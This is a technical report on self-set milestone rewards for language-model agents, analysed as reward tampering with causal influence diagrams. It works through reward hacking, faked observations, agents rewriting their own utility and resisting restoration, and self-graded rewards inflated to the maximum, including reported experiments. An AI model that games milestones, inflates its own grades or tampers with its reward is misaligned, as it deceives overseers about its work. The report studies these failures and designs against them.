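# Self-set milestones and reward tampering: when an agent has no incentive to choose easy goals

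## Milestone rewards, reward tampering and causal influence diagrams

In reinforcement learning, a program or a person scores the outcome of an AI agent's actions with a number, called the reward, and training makes behaviour that earned high rewards more likely. When a task is long, designers often give extra reward for reaching intermediate goals, or milestones. In some recent systems the agent writes these milestones itself (self-set milestones). A coding agent that has to repair a bug might write "produce a test that reproduces the crash", which takes real work and brings the repair closer. It might instead write an easy milestone, one that it is almost certain to reach and that does little for the task, such as "open the file that contains the bug". If both earn the same extra reward, the agent has a reason to choose the easy one.

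An agent that is rewarded for reaching milestones it sets itself controls part of the rule that produces its reward. Researchers analysed this kind of influence, which they called reward tampering, before language models worked as agents, and causal influence diagrams became a main tool for the analysis. Their papers cover reward functions in general and seldom mention milestones, so applying their theorems to milestones requires further argument.

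### Why designers pay for milestones

The simplest way to reward a long task is to give a single reward at the end if the agent succeeded. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, measured the problems this causes on ALFWorld, a collection of text-based household chores. They trained a small language model with GRPO, which samples several attempts at the same task and scores each against the group's average. The model succeeded on 76.7% of the tasks that need at most four steps, but on only 53.5% of those that need more than seven. Throughout training, 39–47% of attempts reached at least one milestone and then failed, and these received the same zero reward as attempts that achieved nothing. A correct early step was also scored as good in one attempt and bad in another, depending on what the agent did afterwards. At the peak,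 more than 40% of repeated actions received such contradictory signals.

Their remedy, BEACON, rewards the steps that lead up to each milestone, with larger rewards for the steps closest to it. Success on the long tasks rose to 92.9%, though part of that gain comes from BEACON also comparing attempts segment by segment. Staged rewards don't suit every model. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, cites work in which smaller models gained from staged rewards while larger ones learned faster from simpler frequent rewards.

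A designer who rewards an agent for reaching milestones must choose who writes them (the setter) and who decides whether the agent has reached them (the grader). In BEACON, people do both in advance. The designers supply a detector for changes in the environment, such as the agent picking up an object or finishing heating it, and the agent does not influence what the detector looks for.

Another model can both supply the milestones and check them. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model, to carry out tasks on websites, using the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro to supply and check the milestones. Gemma's success rate on the WebArena-Lite benchmark rose from 6.4% before this training to 43.0% after it, but an earlier training method had already brought a different open model to 38.4%.

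The agent itself can be the setter, as in the theorem prover of Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Bourbaki*. While it works on a theorem, a language model proposes lemmas, and each lemma becomes a goal in its own right. The agent tries to maximize the expected discounted sum over time of

$$R(s_t, g_0) + \lambda R(s_t, g_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the proof, $g_0$ the original theorem, $g_t$ the goal the agent is working on at that moment, and $R$ is 1 for a solved goal and 0 otherwise. The left-hand term is the task reward, which pays for the task the designer set. The right-hand term is the milestone reward, and $\lambda$ is its weight. The grader here is Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, so the agent cannot pass off an unproved lemma as proved. But a lemma need not be of any use to the final proof, and the formula pays $\lambda$ for a trivial one all the same.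 Zimmer and colleagues used this reward to steer a search through possible proofs, and they note that it could also serve for training. *HIPIF* (2026) describes a language agent that likewise generates its own subgoals, without examples from experts, and whose training penalizes subgoals that do not fit the environment. Some agents grade their own milestones as well, which brings in a separate problem.

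*MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) falls somewhere between these arrangements. It extracts candidate milestones from the agent's successful attempts and weights each by how reliably it accompanies success. The agent doesn't write the milestones, but its past behaviour determines which ones exist.

### A reward function that can change

The theory of reward tampering describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At step $t$ the world is in a state $S_t$ and the agent picks an action $A_t$. The next state follows with probability $T(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t)$, which depends only on the current state and action. Each state yields a reward $R_t$, and the agent tries to maximize the expected sum of rewards over an episode, which is one complete run. Many real agents see only part of the state, so their situation is a partially observable MDP. For example, a web agent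 sees the page but not the server's database.

A standard MDP has one reward function, which never changes, and the designer is supposed to have chosen it so that the most rewarding behaviour is also the behaviour that completes the task. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, question that supposition. They write the reward as

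$$R_t = R(S_t; \Theta_t),$$

where $\Theta_t$ stands for parameters that may differ from one step to the next. One can think of $R$ as a program and of $\Theta_t$ as its settings file at step $t$. The settings in the file define the implemented reward function, the rule that actually produces the agent's reward. A further set of parameters, $\Theta_*$, defines the intended reward function, the rule the designer wants, and the intended reward is $R(S_t; \Theta_*)$. An agent can collect a great deal of the one and very little of the other.

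The model also includes a rule for how the settings change. The probability of $\Theta_{t+1}$ depends on the current settings, the intended settings, the state, and the agent's action $A_t$. This allows for both a user who corrects the reward function halfway through and an agent that edits it.

### Reading incentives off a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the utilities it tries to maximize (here, its rewards), and circles for everything else (called chance nodes). A solid arrow into a circle or diamond means that the node it comes from may causally affect the node it points to. A dotted arrow into a square is an information link. When the agent makes a decision, it knows only the values of the nodes that have information links to that decision.

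Take a task with two actions and an ordinary, unchanging reward function. The agent sees the initial state $S_1$ and picks $A_1$. The two together determine $S_2$. The agent sees $S_2$ and picks $A_2$, which together with $S_2$ determines $S_3$. Rewards $R_2$ and $R_3$ depend on $S_2$ and $S_3$. The solid arrows form these routes from action to reward:

- $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$
- $A_1 \to S_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$
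- $A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$

There are dotted links from $S_1$ to $A_1$ and from $S_2$ to $A_2$.

The diagram helps to find instrumental goals. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its reward. Influencing a node X can therefore be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path, a route that follows the arrows forward, from a decision to a utility. In the two-step task, $S_2$ lies on such a path, but $S_1$ does not. The agent might prefer a different starting state, but no arrow leads from an action back to $S_1$. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of a man deciding whether to run his sprinkler. He would like to control the weather, which affects his lawn, but his sprinkler does not affect the weather, so controlling the weather cannot be an instrumental goal for him.

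The criterion comes from *Agent Incentives* (2021), which uses the term "instrumental control incentive". An earlier paper from the same line of work, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, spells out the definition behind it. Suppose the agent follows an optimal policy $\pi^*$. Now let some alternative decision $d$ act on the world through X alone, while everything else responds to the original decision. The agent has the incentive if, for every optimal policy, there is a situation it might face and some $d$ for which

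$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid pa_D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa_D].$$

Here $U$ is total utility, $pa_D$ is what the agent knows when it decides, and $U_{X_d}$ is the utility that results when X takes the value it would have had under $d$. If no path leads from the decision to X, $d$ does not affect X. If no path leads from X to a utility, changing X does not affect the utility. In both cases the two sides are equal, so a missing path rules out the incentive.

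The converse need not hold for any particular system. Where the path exists, the theorem guarantees only that some set of numbers consistent with the diagram produces the incentive. An arrow from X to Y means that Y may depend on X, but the actual probabilities of Y may be the same whatever X is. In the two-step task, a reward function that gave 1 in every state would leave all the arrows in place, but the agent would have nothing to gain from any of them. Everitt and colleagues therefore use diagrams only to assert that an instrumental goal is absent.

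They add a refinement for nodes that the agent observes. If every path from such a node to a reward runs through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only instrumental reason to influence the node is to make it more informative about something else.

Even if no path runs from an agent's decision through a variable to its utility, the agent may still change that variable as a side effect. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. The insurance payment lies on a path from his decision to his utility and the car does not, so destroying the car is not one of his instrumental goals, even though the fire destroys it. The criterion covers only what an agent could use as a means to reward, which excludes side effects. It also gives only a yes or no answer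 and does not measure how strong an incentive is.

The proof is also limited to diagrams with a single decision. For problems with more decisions, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two workarounds. One is to hold every decision but one fixed, which is unrealistic where the other decisions would adapt. The other is to treat the agent's whole policy as a single decision, but then it is no longer clear which action an incentive belongs to.

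### Tampering with the function and with its input

Reward tampering occurs when an agent inappropriately influences the process that produces its reward. That process usually includes a reward function, a way to give the function information about the world, and perhaps a way for the user to update the function. Everitt and colleagues classify tampering by which part the agent interferes with.

An agent tampers with the reward function when it changes the implemented function by breaking a condition the designer relied on. The simplest example is rewriting the program that computes the reward. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could in principle use it to set its own score. Corrupting the feedback that trains the reward function is also tampering. In *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*,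 Ward, Everitt and colleagues apply the path criterion to a recommender system that learns from its users' reactions. The user's preferences lie on a path from what the system shows to the feedback it receives, so manipulating those preferences can be an instrumental goal.

An agent tampers with the input when it falsifies the information the reward function receives, without changing the function itself. For example, a self-driving car might discover a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. In the formal model, the observation is $O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^O_t)$, and the agent tampers when it pushes $\Theta^O_t$ outside the range of variation the designer intended. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows but stays within that range, while a robot that tapes a picture over the lens goes outside it.

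Gaming a flawed rule differs from tampering with the reward function because the agent leaves the rule unchanged. The usual example is Boat Race, a small grid on which an agent should complete laps but earns reward for stepping onto arrow tiles. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models a text version of it, and GPT-5-mini settled into stepping on and off a single arrow tile. The prompts did not mention the goal, so confusion about the task may partly explain such behaviour. When the researchers told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its score on the intended task rose from −9.06 to 21.96, against a maximum of about 45.

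The same suite includes Tomato Watering, a case of input tampering in which the agent can make dry tomatoes look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26 there but 3.41 on the intended measure, which is consistent with it exploiting the false observations.

The boundary between reward tampering and gaming is blurred here. Everitt and colleagues generally exclude gaming from reward tampering, yet they also describe input tampering, in which a false input causes the reward function to give the wrong reward, as a variety of gaming. Their definition of tampering with the function also depends on interpretation, because someone has to decide which part of the world counts as the reward function and which conditions the designer was relying on. A standard MDP specifies neither. Self-set milestones raise these questions because the designer has invited the agent to write part of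 the rule.

### Rocks and diamonds

The standard illustration is a gridworld, a board of squares on which an agent moves about and pushes objects. The user wants diamonds in a goal area and no rocks, so the intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. In the version with a changeable reward function, the implemented reward is

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal}).$$

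Each of the two parameters has its own square on the board, and its value flips between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on that square. Both values are wrong at the start, so the agent is rewarded for rocks and penalized for diamonds. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the values. The designer relies on the agent neither to avoid the user nor to step on the parameters' squares.

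Suppose the board holds one diamond and two rocks, and the goal area has room for all three. Under the intended settings, the agent can get at most 1 reward per step, by putting the diamond in the goal area and keeping the rocks out. Under the faulty initial settings, it can get 2 by putting the rocks in and keeping the diamond out. If it avoids the user and flips the diamond parameter, each object in the goal area gives +1, so it can get 3 per step by putting all three there. Under the user's intended settings, that result is worth −1 per step. Everitt and colleagues conclude that an optimal standard agent will set both parameters to +1 and collect both rocks and diamonds.

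The diagram for this problem adds the parameters $\Theta_2$ and $\Theta_3$ to the two-step task. The agent can now influence its reward in two ways. It can move objects, which is what the user wants, through the path $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$. It can also change what the objects are worth, through the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$. The diagram shows that the agent can tamper, but the numbers on the board are needed to show that it gains by doing so.

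Another version illustrates input tampering. The reward function counts the diamonds visible in the goal area, and the agent sees only four squares at a time. The agent can visit a special square to add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to the camera. It gets the highest reward by covering all four squares with fakes and then walking to the goal area, without moving any real diamonds.

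Agents do learn to tamper on boards like these. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter trained agents on an earlier design, in which the agent can push around the words that state which objects give reward. The board has more rocks than diamonds, and a standard agent soon learned to get more reward by tampering with the rule. It collected more reward than an agent that judged its plans by the reward function in force when it chose, but was much worse at gathering diamonds.

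## Why choosing a milestone changes the agent's own reward function

In rocks and diamonds, the agent can change its reward function by stepping on a square that the designer hoped it would avoid. An agent that sets its own milestones changes its reward function every time it writes one, and does so at the designer's request. Everitt and colleagues' model of a changeable reward function fits both cases. This report applies it to milestones, which they do not discuss.

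### The milestone as a reward parameter

Let $G_t$ be the milestone in force at step $t$. The parameters $\Theta_t$ of the implemented reward function then have two parts: a description of the task, which the agent cannot alter, and $G_t$, which it can. The reward is

$$R_t = R_{\text{task}}(S_t) + \lambda\, C(S_t, G_t),$$

where $C$ is 1 at the step where the agent reaches the milestone and 0 at every other step. Each action also has two parts, namely what the agent does in the world and what it writes as its milestone. If it writes $g$, then $G_{t+1} = g$. If it writes nothing, the old milestone stays in force.

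In the diagram, $G_2$ takes the place of $\Theta_2$. Two kinds of path now lead from the first action through the milestone to a reward:

- $A_1 \to G_2 \to R_2$
- $A_1 \to G_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$

Along the longer path, the milestone guides the agent's next action, which changes the world. Designers ask for milestones for this reason. The shorter path lets the milestone change what counts as an achievement, even if the world stays the same. If $\lambda$ is zero, the shorter path disappears and the milestone only guides the agent's actions. If $\lambda$ is positive, influencing the milestone for the sake of its reward becomes a possible instrumental goal, though whether the agent gains by doing so depends on the parameter values.

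A designer could instead treat the milestone as part of the state of the world. The best policy would be the same, because the agent would still maximize the same total reward. But the model would no longer distinguish achieving something from changing what counts as an achievement.

### Bourbaki and the trivial lemma

Bourbaki, the theorem prover that proposes its own lemmas, uses this second description. Zimmer and colleagues model its task as a self-generated goal-conditioned MDP, in which each state pairs a proof state $s_t$ with a goal $g_t$, and the agent itself supplies the new goals. In its reward formula, $g_t$ corresponds to $G_t$.

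Bourbaki looks for proofs by growing a tree. It picks a promising node, prompts a language model for the next proof step, adds the step if Lean accepts it, and passes the new node's value back up to the root. A node is promising if its average value so far is high, and rarely visited nodes get a bonus. In the experiments, a node's value combined measures of depth with the number of lemmas solved. The search therefore visits branches with many solved lemmas more often.

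Zimmer and colleagues tested Bourbaki on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems translated into Lean. It solved 26 of 658 problems with 512 samples per problem, while the best earlier model of its size had solved 23 with 1,024. Comparisons that hold the underlying model fixed are more informative about the subgoals. With 128 samples per problem, adding Bourbaki's search raised one model from 15 solved problems to 23, and another only from 7 to 8.

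The headline figure is somewhat doubtful, because *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces the benchmark's leaderboard from January 2026, which lists Bourbaki with 14 solved problems at the same budget. Both numbers are now far behind the prover described in Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026), which had solved all 672 problems in the benchmark's current version by August 2026. Its proofs average about 18 lemmas and theorems each, so intermediate results are useful in this field.

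Bourbaki's reward formula rewards trivial lemmas, and its node values do not penalize them. The damage is limited because trivial lemmas, however many there are, do not count as a solved problem. They can still lead the search into unproductive branches, and if designers used the same reward to train the language models, the models could learn to write trivial lemmas.

A guard against trivial lemmas takes some work, as Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026), in *ImProver 2*, found when they trained a small model to rewrite finished proofs. One of their measures of a good rewrite is modularity, the number of separate subproofs, and a model can raise that number by padding. They count a subproof only if it passes several tests:

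- It must not duplicate an earlier goal or restate the goal it came from. The program first puts goals into a standard form, so renaming variables does not help.
- It must take more than two steps, which excludes goals that a single automated command can close.
- The main proof must use its result, or another subproof that itself counts must use it. Two lemmas that only cite each other do not count.

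Ahuja and colleagues say that some debatable decompositions still pass the filter. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a similar precaution in another prover, whose model is trained only on proofs that pass measures of nontriviality. Both filters work on finished proofs, but Bourbaki has to assign a value to a lemma during the search, before it is known whether the final proof will use it.

### An agent that may rewrite its whole goal

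Bourbaki can change only part of its reward, since the original theorem always stays in the formula. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyses the extreme case of an agent that can replace its entire goal. At each step the agent chooses a pair $a_t = (\check a_t, u_{t+1})$, where $\check a_t$ is an action in the world and $u_{t+1}$ is its next utility function. A utility function gives every possible history a score between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later scores by a factor $\gamma < 1$.

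They call an agent hedonistic if it values the future by the utility function it will have in the future. With $h$ for the history so far and $h'$ for the history one step later, such an agent maximizes

$$Q(h, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_{t+1}(h') + \gamma V(h')\,\right],$$

where $V(h')$ is the value of carrying on with the same policy. The important detail is the index on $u_{t+1}$. The agent scores the outcome of its action with a function that it chose as part of that same action.

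The utility function $u'$ gives 1 to every history. The theorem is that a policy that always adopts $u'$ is optimal for a hedonistic agent, whatever it does in the world. No score exceeds 1, so no policy can be worth more than $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. A policy that always adopts $u'$ scores 1 at every step, so it is worth exactly that much.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. It discovers that a bug in the interface lets it type a command that sets its utility function to a constant 1. After that, its moves do not matter to it, and it only needs to make sure that nobody restores the old function. In the worst case, they write, the agent would care only about surviving, though it might instead be indifferent to being shut down. The paper's other two kinds of agent, "ignorant" and "realistic", judge the future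 by their current utility function and have no incentive to change it in this way.

The theorem does not mention milestones and applies to them only in part. If the agent may write any milestone, it can choose one that always holds, such as "the repository exists". It then receives $\lambda$ whatever else it does, and no other single milestone can give it more. To that extent the proof applies unchanged. But the task reward remains, and the agent can raise it only by doing the task.

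An ideal planner would therefore write "the repository exists", take the milestone reward, and then do exactly the work it would have done under a better milestone. The only loss would be the guidance that the extra reward was supposed to give, since every attempt would earn the same $\lambda$. An easy milestone can harm the task itself only if the choice of milestone affects how well the agent works afterwards.

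There is some evidence that planning sub-questions in advance helps language models. In *Plan Before Search*, Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models to list sub-questions in order before searching for an answer. Across 12 models, accuracy on questions that need several searches was on average 0.053 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) than with a similar method without plans. The average gain falls to about 0.041 if we exclude one model that the method without plans failed to train. The planning models also received an extra round of fine-tuning on good examples, which may account for part of the gain.

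### The bug-fix example

In a worked example with invented figures, the coding agent that has to repair a bug receives a task reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. It writes its milestone before it starts.

If it writes "open the file", it reaches the milestone with probability 1 and then repairs the bug with probability 0.3. If it writes "write a test that reproduces the bug", it reaches the milestone with probability 0.6 and repairs the bug with probability 0.5. The expected returns are

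$$\text{easy: } 0.3 + \lambda \qquad\qquad \text{demanding: } 0.5 + 0.6\lambda.$$

The easy milestone gives the higher return when $0.4\lambda > 0.2$, or $\lambda > 0.5$. At $\lambda = 0.6$, for example, it returns 0.90 and the other milestone returns 0.86, so an agent that maximizes its reward gives up two repairs in every ten for the easy milestone.

For any two milestones of this kind the threshold is

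$$\lambda^* = \frac{q_d - q_e}{p_e - p_d},$$

where $p$ is the probability of reaching the milestone, $q$ the probability of completing the task, and the subscripts stand for demanding and easy. The numerator is what the demanding milestone adds to the chance of success, and the denominator is how much less likely the agent is to reach it. If the agent could write the test only 20% of the time, with the same chances of repair, the threshold would fall to 0.25. If it could do so 90% of the time, the threshold would rise to 2. So the temptation is greatest for an agent that is still bad at the demanding step, which is also the agent that most needs help from milestone rewards. A designer cannot choose a safe $\lambda$ once and for all, because these probabilities change as the agent learns.

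The threshold falls much further if the agent can claim several milestones. Ten easy ones, such as "open the file" and "read the first function", return $0.3 + 10\lambda$, which exceeds $0.5 + 0.6\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is above $0.2/9.4$, or about 0.021. At $\lambda = 0.1$, three easy milestones are enough.

That calculation assumes that the easy milestones crowd out the demanding one, perhaps because the agent has limited time. If the agent can write the test and also claim nine easy milestones, it gets $0.5 + 9.6\lambda$. This is more than it gets from ten easy milestones whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.5, as before. The agent would then pad its list without neglecting the test, and the padding would do little harm to the repair.

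### Caps, gates and penalties

The simplest protection is to cap the total milestone reward for one attempt. Designers can also make the milestone reward depend on the outcome of the task, or give no bonus and only deduct reward for missed milestones.

The effect of a gate depends on how often the agent both reaches the milestone and completes the task. Suppose that, after choosing the demanding milestone, the agent repairs the bug only when it has written the test. It then does both with probability 0.5, and writes the test but fails to repair the bug with probability 0.1. The table gives the expected returns under this assumption, and the value of $\lambda$ above which easy milestones give the higher expected return.

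| Rule for milestone reward | One easy milestone | Demanding milestone | One easy wins above | Ten easy win above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$ for each milestone | $0.3 + \lambda$ | $0.5 + 0.6\lambda$ | 0.5 | 0.021 |
| At most $\lambda$ per attempt | $0.3 + \lambda$ | $0.5 + 0.6\lambda$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only if the repair fails | $0.3 + 0.7\lambda$ | $0.5 + 0.1\lambda$ | 0.33 | 0.029 |
| Only if the repair succeeds | $0.3 + 0.3\lambda$ | $0.5 + 0.5\lambda$ | never | 0.08 |
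| Only if the repair succeeds, at most $\lambda$ | $0.3 + 0.3\lambda$ | $0.5 + 0.5\lambda$ | never | never |
| Minus $\lambda$ for each missed milestone | $0.3$ | $0.5 - 0.4\lambda$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A cap removes the gain from adding easy milestones but leaves the original threshold of 0.5 in place. Penalties have the same effect. The agent gains nothing by adding milestones, but it still has a 40% chance of a deduction if it chooses the demanding milestone, compared with no chance if it chooses the easy one.

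Some designers chose penalties to prevent this kind of farming. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes agents that could meet a requirement for repeated attempts at a fix by running the same test command several times. The remedy was to score each step either −1 or 0, so that agents could not accumulate a positive score. *HIPIF* penalizes an agent if a subgoal it writes names an object that is absent from the environment, or ends in a failure message during an otherwise successful attempt. An easy subgoal such as "Open the file" would incur neither penalty.

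*Plan Before Search* uses the gate that pays only after failure. Its reward is

$$R = R_{\text{ans}} + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{ans}} = 0]\,(0.1\,R_{\text{fmt}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{plan}}).$$

$R_{\text{ans}}$ measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. $R_{\text{fmt}}$ rewards the correct layout, and $R_{\text{plan}}$ rewards the agent for reasoning about the sub-questions it wrote. $R_{\text{fmt}}$ and $R_{\text{plan}}$ count only when the answer shares no words with the correct one. Qian, Liang and colleagues set this condition to avoid disturbing attempts that were already at least partly right.

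In the bug-fix example, this kind of gate makes matters worse for a single milestone by lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.33. An agent that writes the test usually goes on to repair the bug, and then the test earns nothing extra. The easy milestone earns its reward whenever the agent fails to fix the bug. *Plan Before Search* is protected mainly by the small size of its extra terms, which add up to at most 0.2, against 1 for a fully correct answer. $R_{\text{plan}}$ is also an average over the sub-questions, so writing more of them does not raise it. The gate still has an odd effect at its boundary, where an answer with an overlap score of 0.1 earns 0.1 but a well-formatted answer that is entirely wrong can earn 0.2.

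These limits did not prevent reward hacking. $R_{\text{plan}}$ compares the words of each sub-question with the words of the reasoning that follows. In an early version, the reward rose steadily with the overlap, and the model learned to copy its plan word for word into its reasoning. Training collapsed around step 90, and the average score fell from 0.6 to 0.1. Qian, Liang and colleagues fixed this by giving full marks for any overlap above 0.25. Copying still earns full marks, but it no longer earns more than ordinary reasoning about the sub-question.

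The small weight may have protected less than the table suggests, because the researchers trained with GRPO, which scores attempts against each other. If all attempts at a question fail, they have the same task reward, so the plan and format terms alone determine which attempts training favours, however small their weights. A threshold on $\lambda$ calculated from average returns does not account for these groups.

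The table supports the opposite gate, which gives reward only after success. With one milestone, the demanding choice is then better at every $\lambda$, provided the agent both writes the test and repairs the bug at least 30% of the time. *H²R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) tested such a gate on mathematics problems, with a language model grading the quality of the reasoning. A correct answer received between 0.6 and 1 depending on that grade, and a wrong answer received 0. The trained model solved 45.65% of the test problems with this gate, 41.30% when wrong answers could receive some reward, and 39.13% with no gate. Without the gate, 34.2% of the wrong answers received a high grade for their reasoning. However, the dataset has only 151 problems, and 105 were used for training, so the difference between the full gate and no gate is three of the 46 test problems. The people who wrote the problems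 also supplied the intermediate steps, so the experiment did not test self-set milestones.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training language models, reports that the same kind of gate stopped a model from raising its reward while its answers got worse. It also notes the main drawback, which is that if the model almost never succeeds, the gate almost never opens and the model learns nothing from the extra reward. Designers add milestones to long tasks because success is rare, so this gate withholds the reward where they most want it. In the ALFWorld experiments, a success gate would have given no reward for the many attempts that reached a milestone and then failed.

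One compromise is to change $\lambda$ over time. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes training a video-editing agent with an extra reward for good working steps. When the weight on this reward was fixed, the agent learned to keep gathering evidence without delivering a result. It ran out of room in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3% when only the result counted. The researchers then reduced the weight to zero between the 20th and 30th updates. On three of the four types of task, the agent did about as well as with the task reward alone (0.568 against 0.559). On the fourth, it improved by 0.141 over the untrained model, compared with 0.050 with the task reward alone. In the bug-fix example, $\lambda$ would be high while the agent learns to write tests and fall below every threshold later. The agent could still learn to write easy milestones in the early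 phase, and only the task reward would then be left to correct this.

### Tampering or gaming?

An agent that sets itself an easy milestone, such as "open the file", has changed its reward function to get more reward. It has also written a milestone, as the designer asked. Whether this is reward tampering or gaming a flawed rule depends on what the designer was relying on.

Everitt and colleagues define tampering as changing the reward function by breaking a condition the designer relied on, even if the designer never stated it. They formalize these conditions as a set of permitted combinations of states and actions. For self-set milestones, the designer would have to decide which milestones the agent may write in which situations.

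Suppose the designer only requires the agent to write one milestone, in the right format, before it starts work. Then "open the file" is permitted, and the agent is gaming a bad rule under which any milestone earns $\lambda$. If the designer was instead counting on milestones that bring the repair substantially closer, the same milestone breaks a condition and the agent has tampered. The agent's behaviour and incentive are the same in both cases.

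The stricter reading makes "tampering" too broad to be useful if it lets designers rely on unstated conditions as broad as "the agent will not choose anything unhelpful", because nearly every exploit that touches the reward function would then count. The term is more useful where the designer could have said in advance what was off limits. Those limits are still hard to state. For example, a designer might require every milestone to be a step the repair cannot be done without, but opening the file meets that requirement.

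Some changes are clearly reward tampering even though the agent has permission to write milestones. If the designer expects the agent to commit to a milestone before starting, the agent tampers when it later replaces that milestone with a description of whatever it happened to achieve. Editing $\lambda$ or altering the record so that one milestone counts twice is also tampering, because the permission covers only the content of the milestone.

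Aleph is a real example of an agent with a limited right to change its own goal. While working on PutnamBench, it found 28 problems whose Lean statement did not match the original English, and it proposed corrections. A prover that can do this could make its work easier by proposing a weaker theorem. The condition here was explicit, because the English text fixed what each statement should mean, and staff at Logical Intelligence checked every correction by hand. The benchmark's maintainers accepted all 28. If Aleph had replaced a hard theorem with an easy one, it would have been tampering, even though it was allowed to propose changes.

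## When the agent also grades its own milestones

Aleph could propose changes to its theorems, but people decided whether each change was right. Many agents have no such outside check, and a language model decides whether they have reached their milestones. If that model is the agent itself or a copy of it, the agent doesn't need an easy milestone to collect the milestone reward, because it can set a hard one and judge that it has reached it even when it hasn't.

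### Three ways to grade one's own work

Let $C_t$ be the verdict on a milestone at step $t$, so the milestone reward is $\lambda C_t$. With an honest outside grader, the verdict depends only on the state of the world and the milestone. Self-grading adds a path from the agent's action to the verdict, and this path differs across three arrangements.

When the agent reports its own grade, it outputs that grade as part of its action. The path is $A_1 \to C_2 \to R_2$, which bypasses the state of the world.

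With a frozen grader, the designer uses a copy of the model saved before training and shows it the transcript $O_2$, the record of what the agent did and wrote. The path from the agent's action to its reward is $A_1 \to O_2 \to C_2 \to R_2$. The agent cannot change how the copy judges, but it writes much of what the copy reads. This invites input tampering, like taping a picture over a camera lens.

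With a live grader, the model grades its own transcripts with its current weights during training. The path through the transcript remains, and training adds a second path because rewards change the weights that grade the next batch of transcripts. Under the path criterion, this second path gives the agent no instrumental goal as long as training scores each attempt only on its own reward, because the path leads to the rewards of later attempts. The grader may still become more lenient as a side effect. If the agent planned across updates, influencing its future grader could become an instrumental goal, and that would be tampering with the reward function itself.

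### A lemma about self-reported grades

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, give conditions under which manipulating a grade is always better than working for it. ("Wireheading" is an older word for tampering with one's own reward.) In their model the implemented reward $\tilde R(o)$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on an observation $o$, while the intended reward depends on the true state. They call an action task-focused if it affects the observation only by changing the state. They then make three assumptions:

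- Some manipulating action $a_w$ gives an expected reward of 1, whatever the state.
- No task-focused action gives an expected reward above some bound $r_{\text{task}}$, which is less than 1.
- The action $a_w$ is available in every state.

The lemma is that $a_w$ is then strictly better than every task-focused action, in every state and for every discount factor $\gamma < 1$. As in the theorem about agents that rewrite their whole goal, no policy can be worth more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, and an agent that always chooses $a_w$ gets exactly that. An agent that starts with a task-focused action gets at most $r_{\text{task}}$ now and at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ from everything that follows. The difference is at least

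$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0.$$

To apply this to language models, Africa and Ting define an action as an answer and a grade between 0 and 1, with the grade as the whole reward. A grade of 1 then earns more reward than an honest grade whenever the answer is less than perfect.

The lemma implies that the agent will inflate its grades, but not that its answers will be bad. Once the grade is the whole reward, a good answer and a nonsensical one receive the same reward if both are graded 1, so the agent has no reason either to do the task or to neglect it. An agent with self-graded milestones is in a better position because it still receives a task reward for doing the task.

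The second assumption also matters for milestones, although Africa and Ting do not discuss this. The assumption fails for an easy milestone such as "open the file", because the agent can reach it every time and an honest grade is already 1. An agent needs to inflate its grades only if it has set itself a milestone it might fail.

### What happened when models set their own reward

Africa and Ting tested the prediction on two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, or summarize a news article in one sentence. For summaries, accuracy meant ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Each training run lasted 500 rounds over 100 examples, under one of three conditions:

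- In Control, the model only answered, and its reward was the external score.
- In Honest, the model answered and then graded itself, but its reward was still the external score.
- In Selfgrade, the model answered and graded itself, and its reward was its own grade.

Honest and Selfgrade used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from whether the grade controls the reward.

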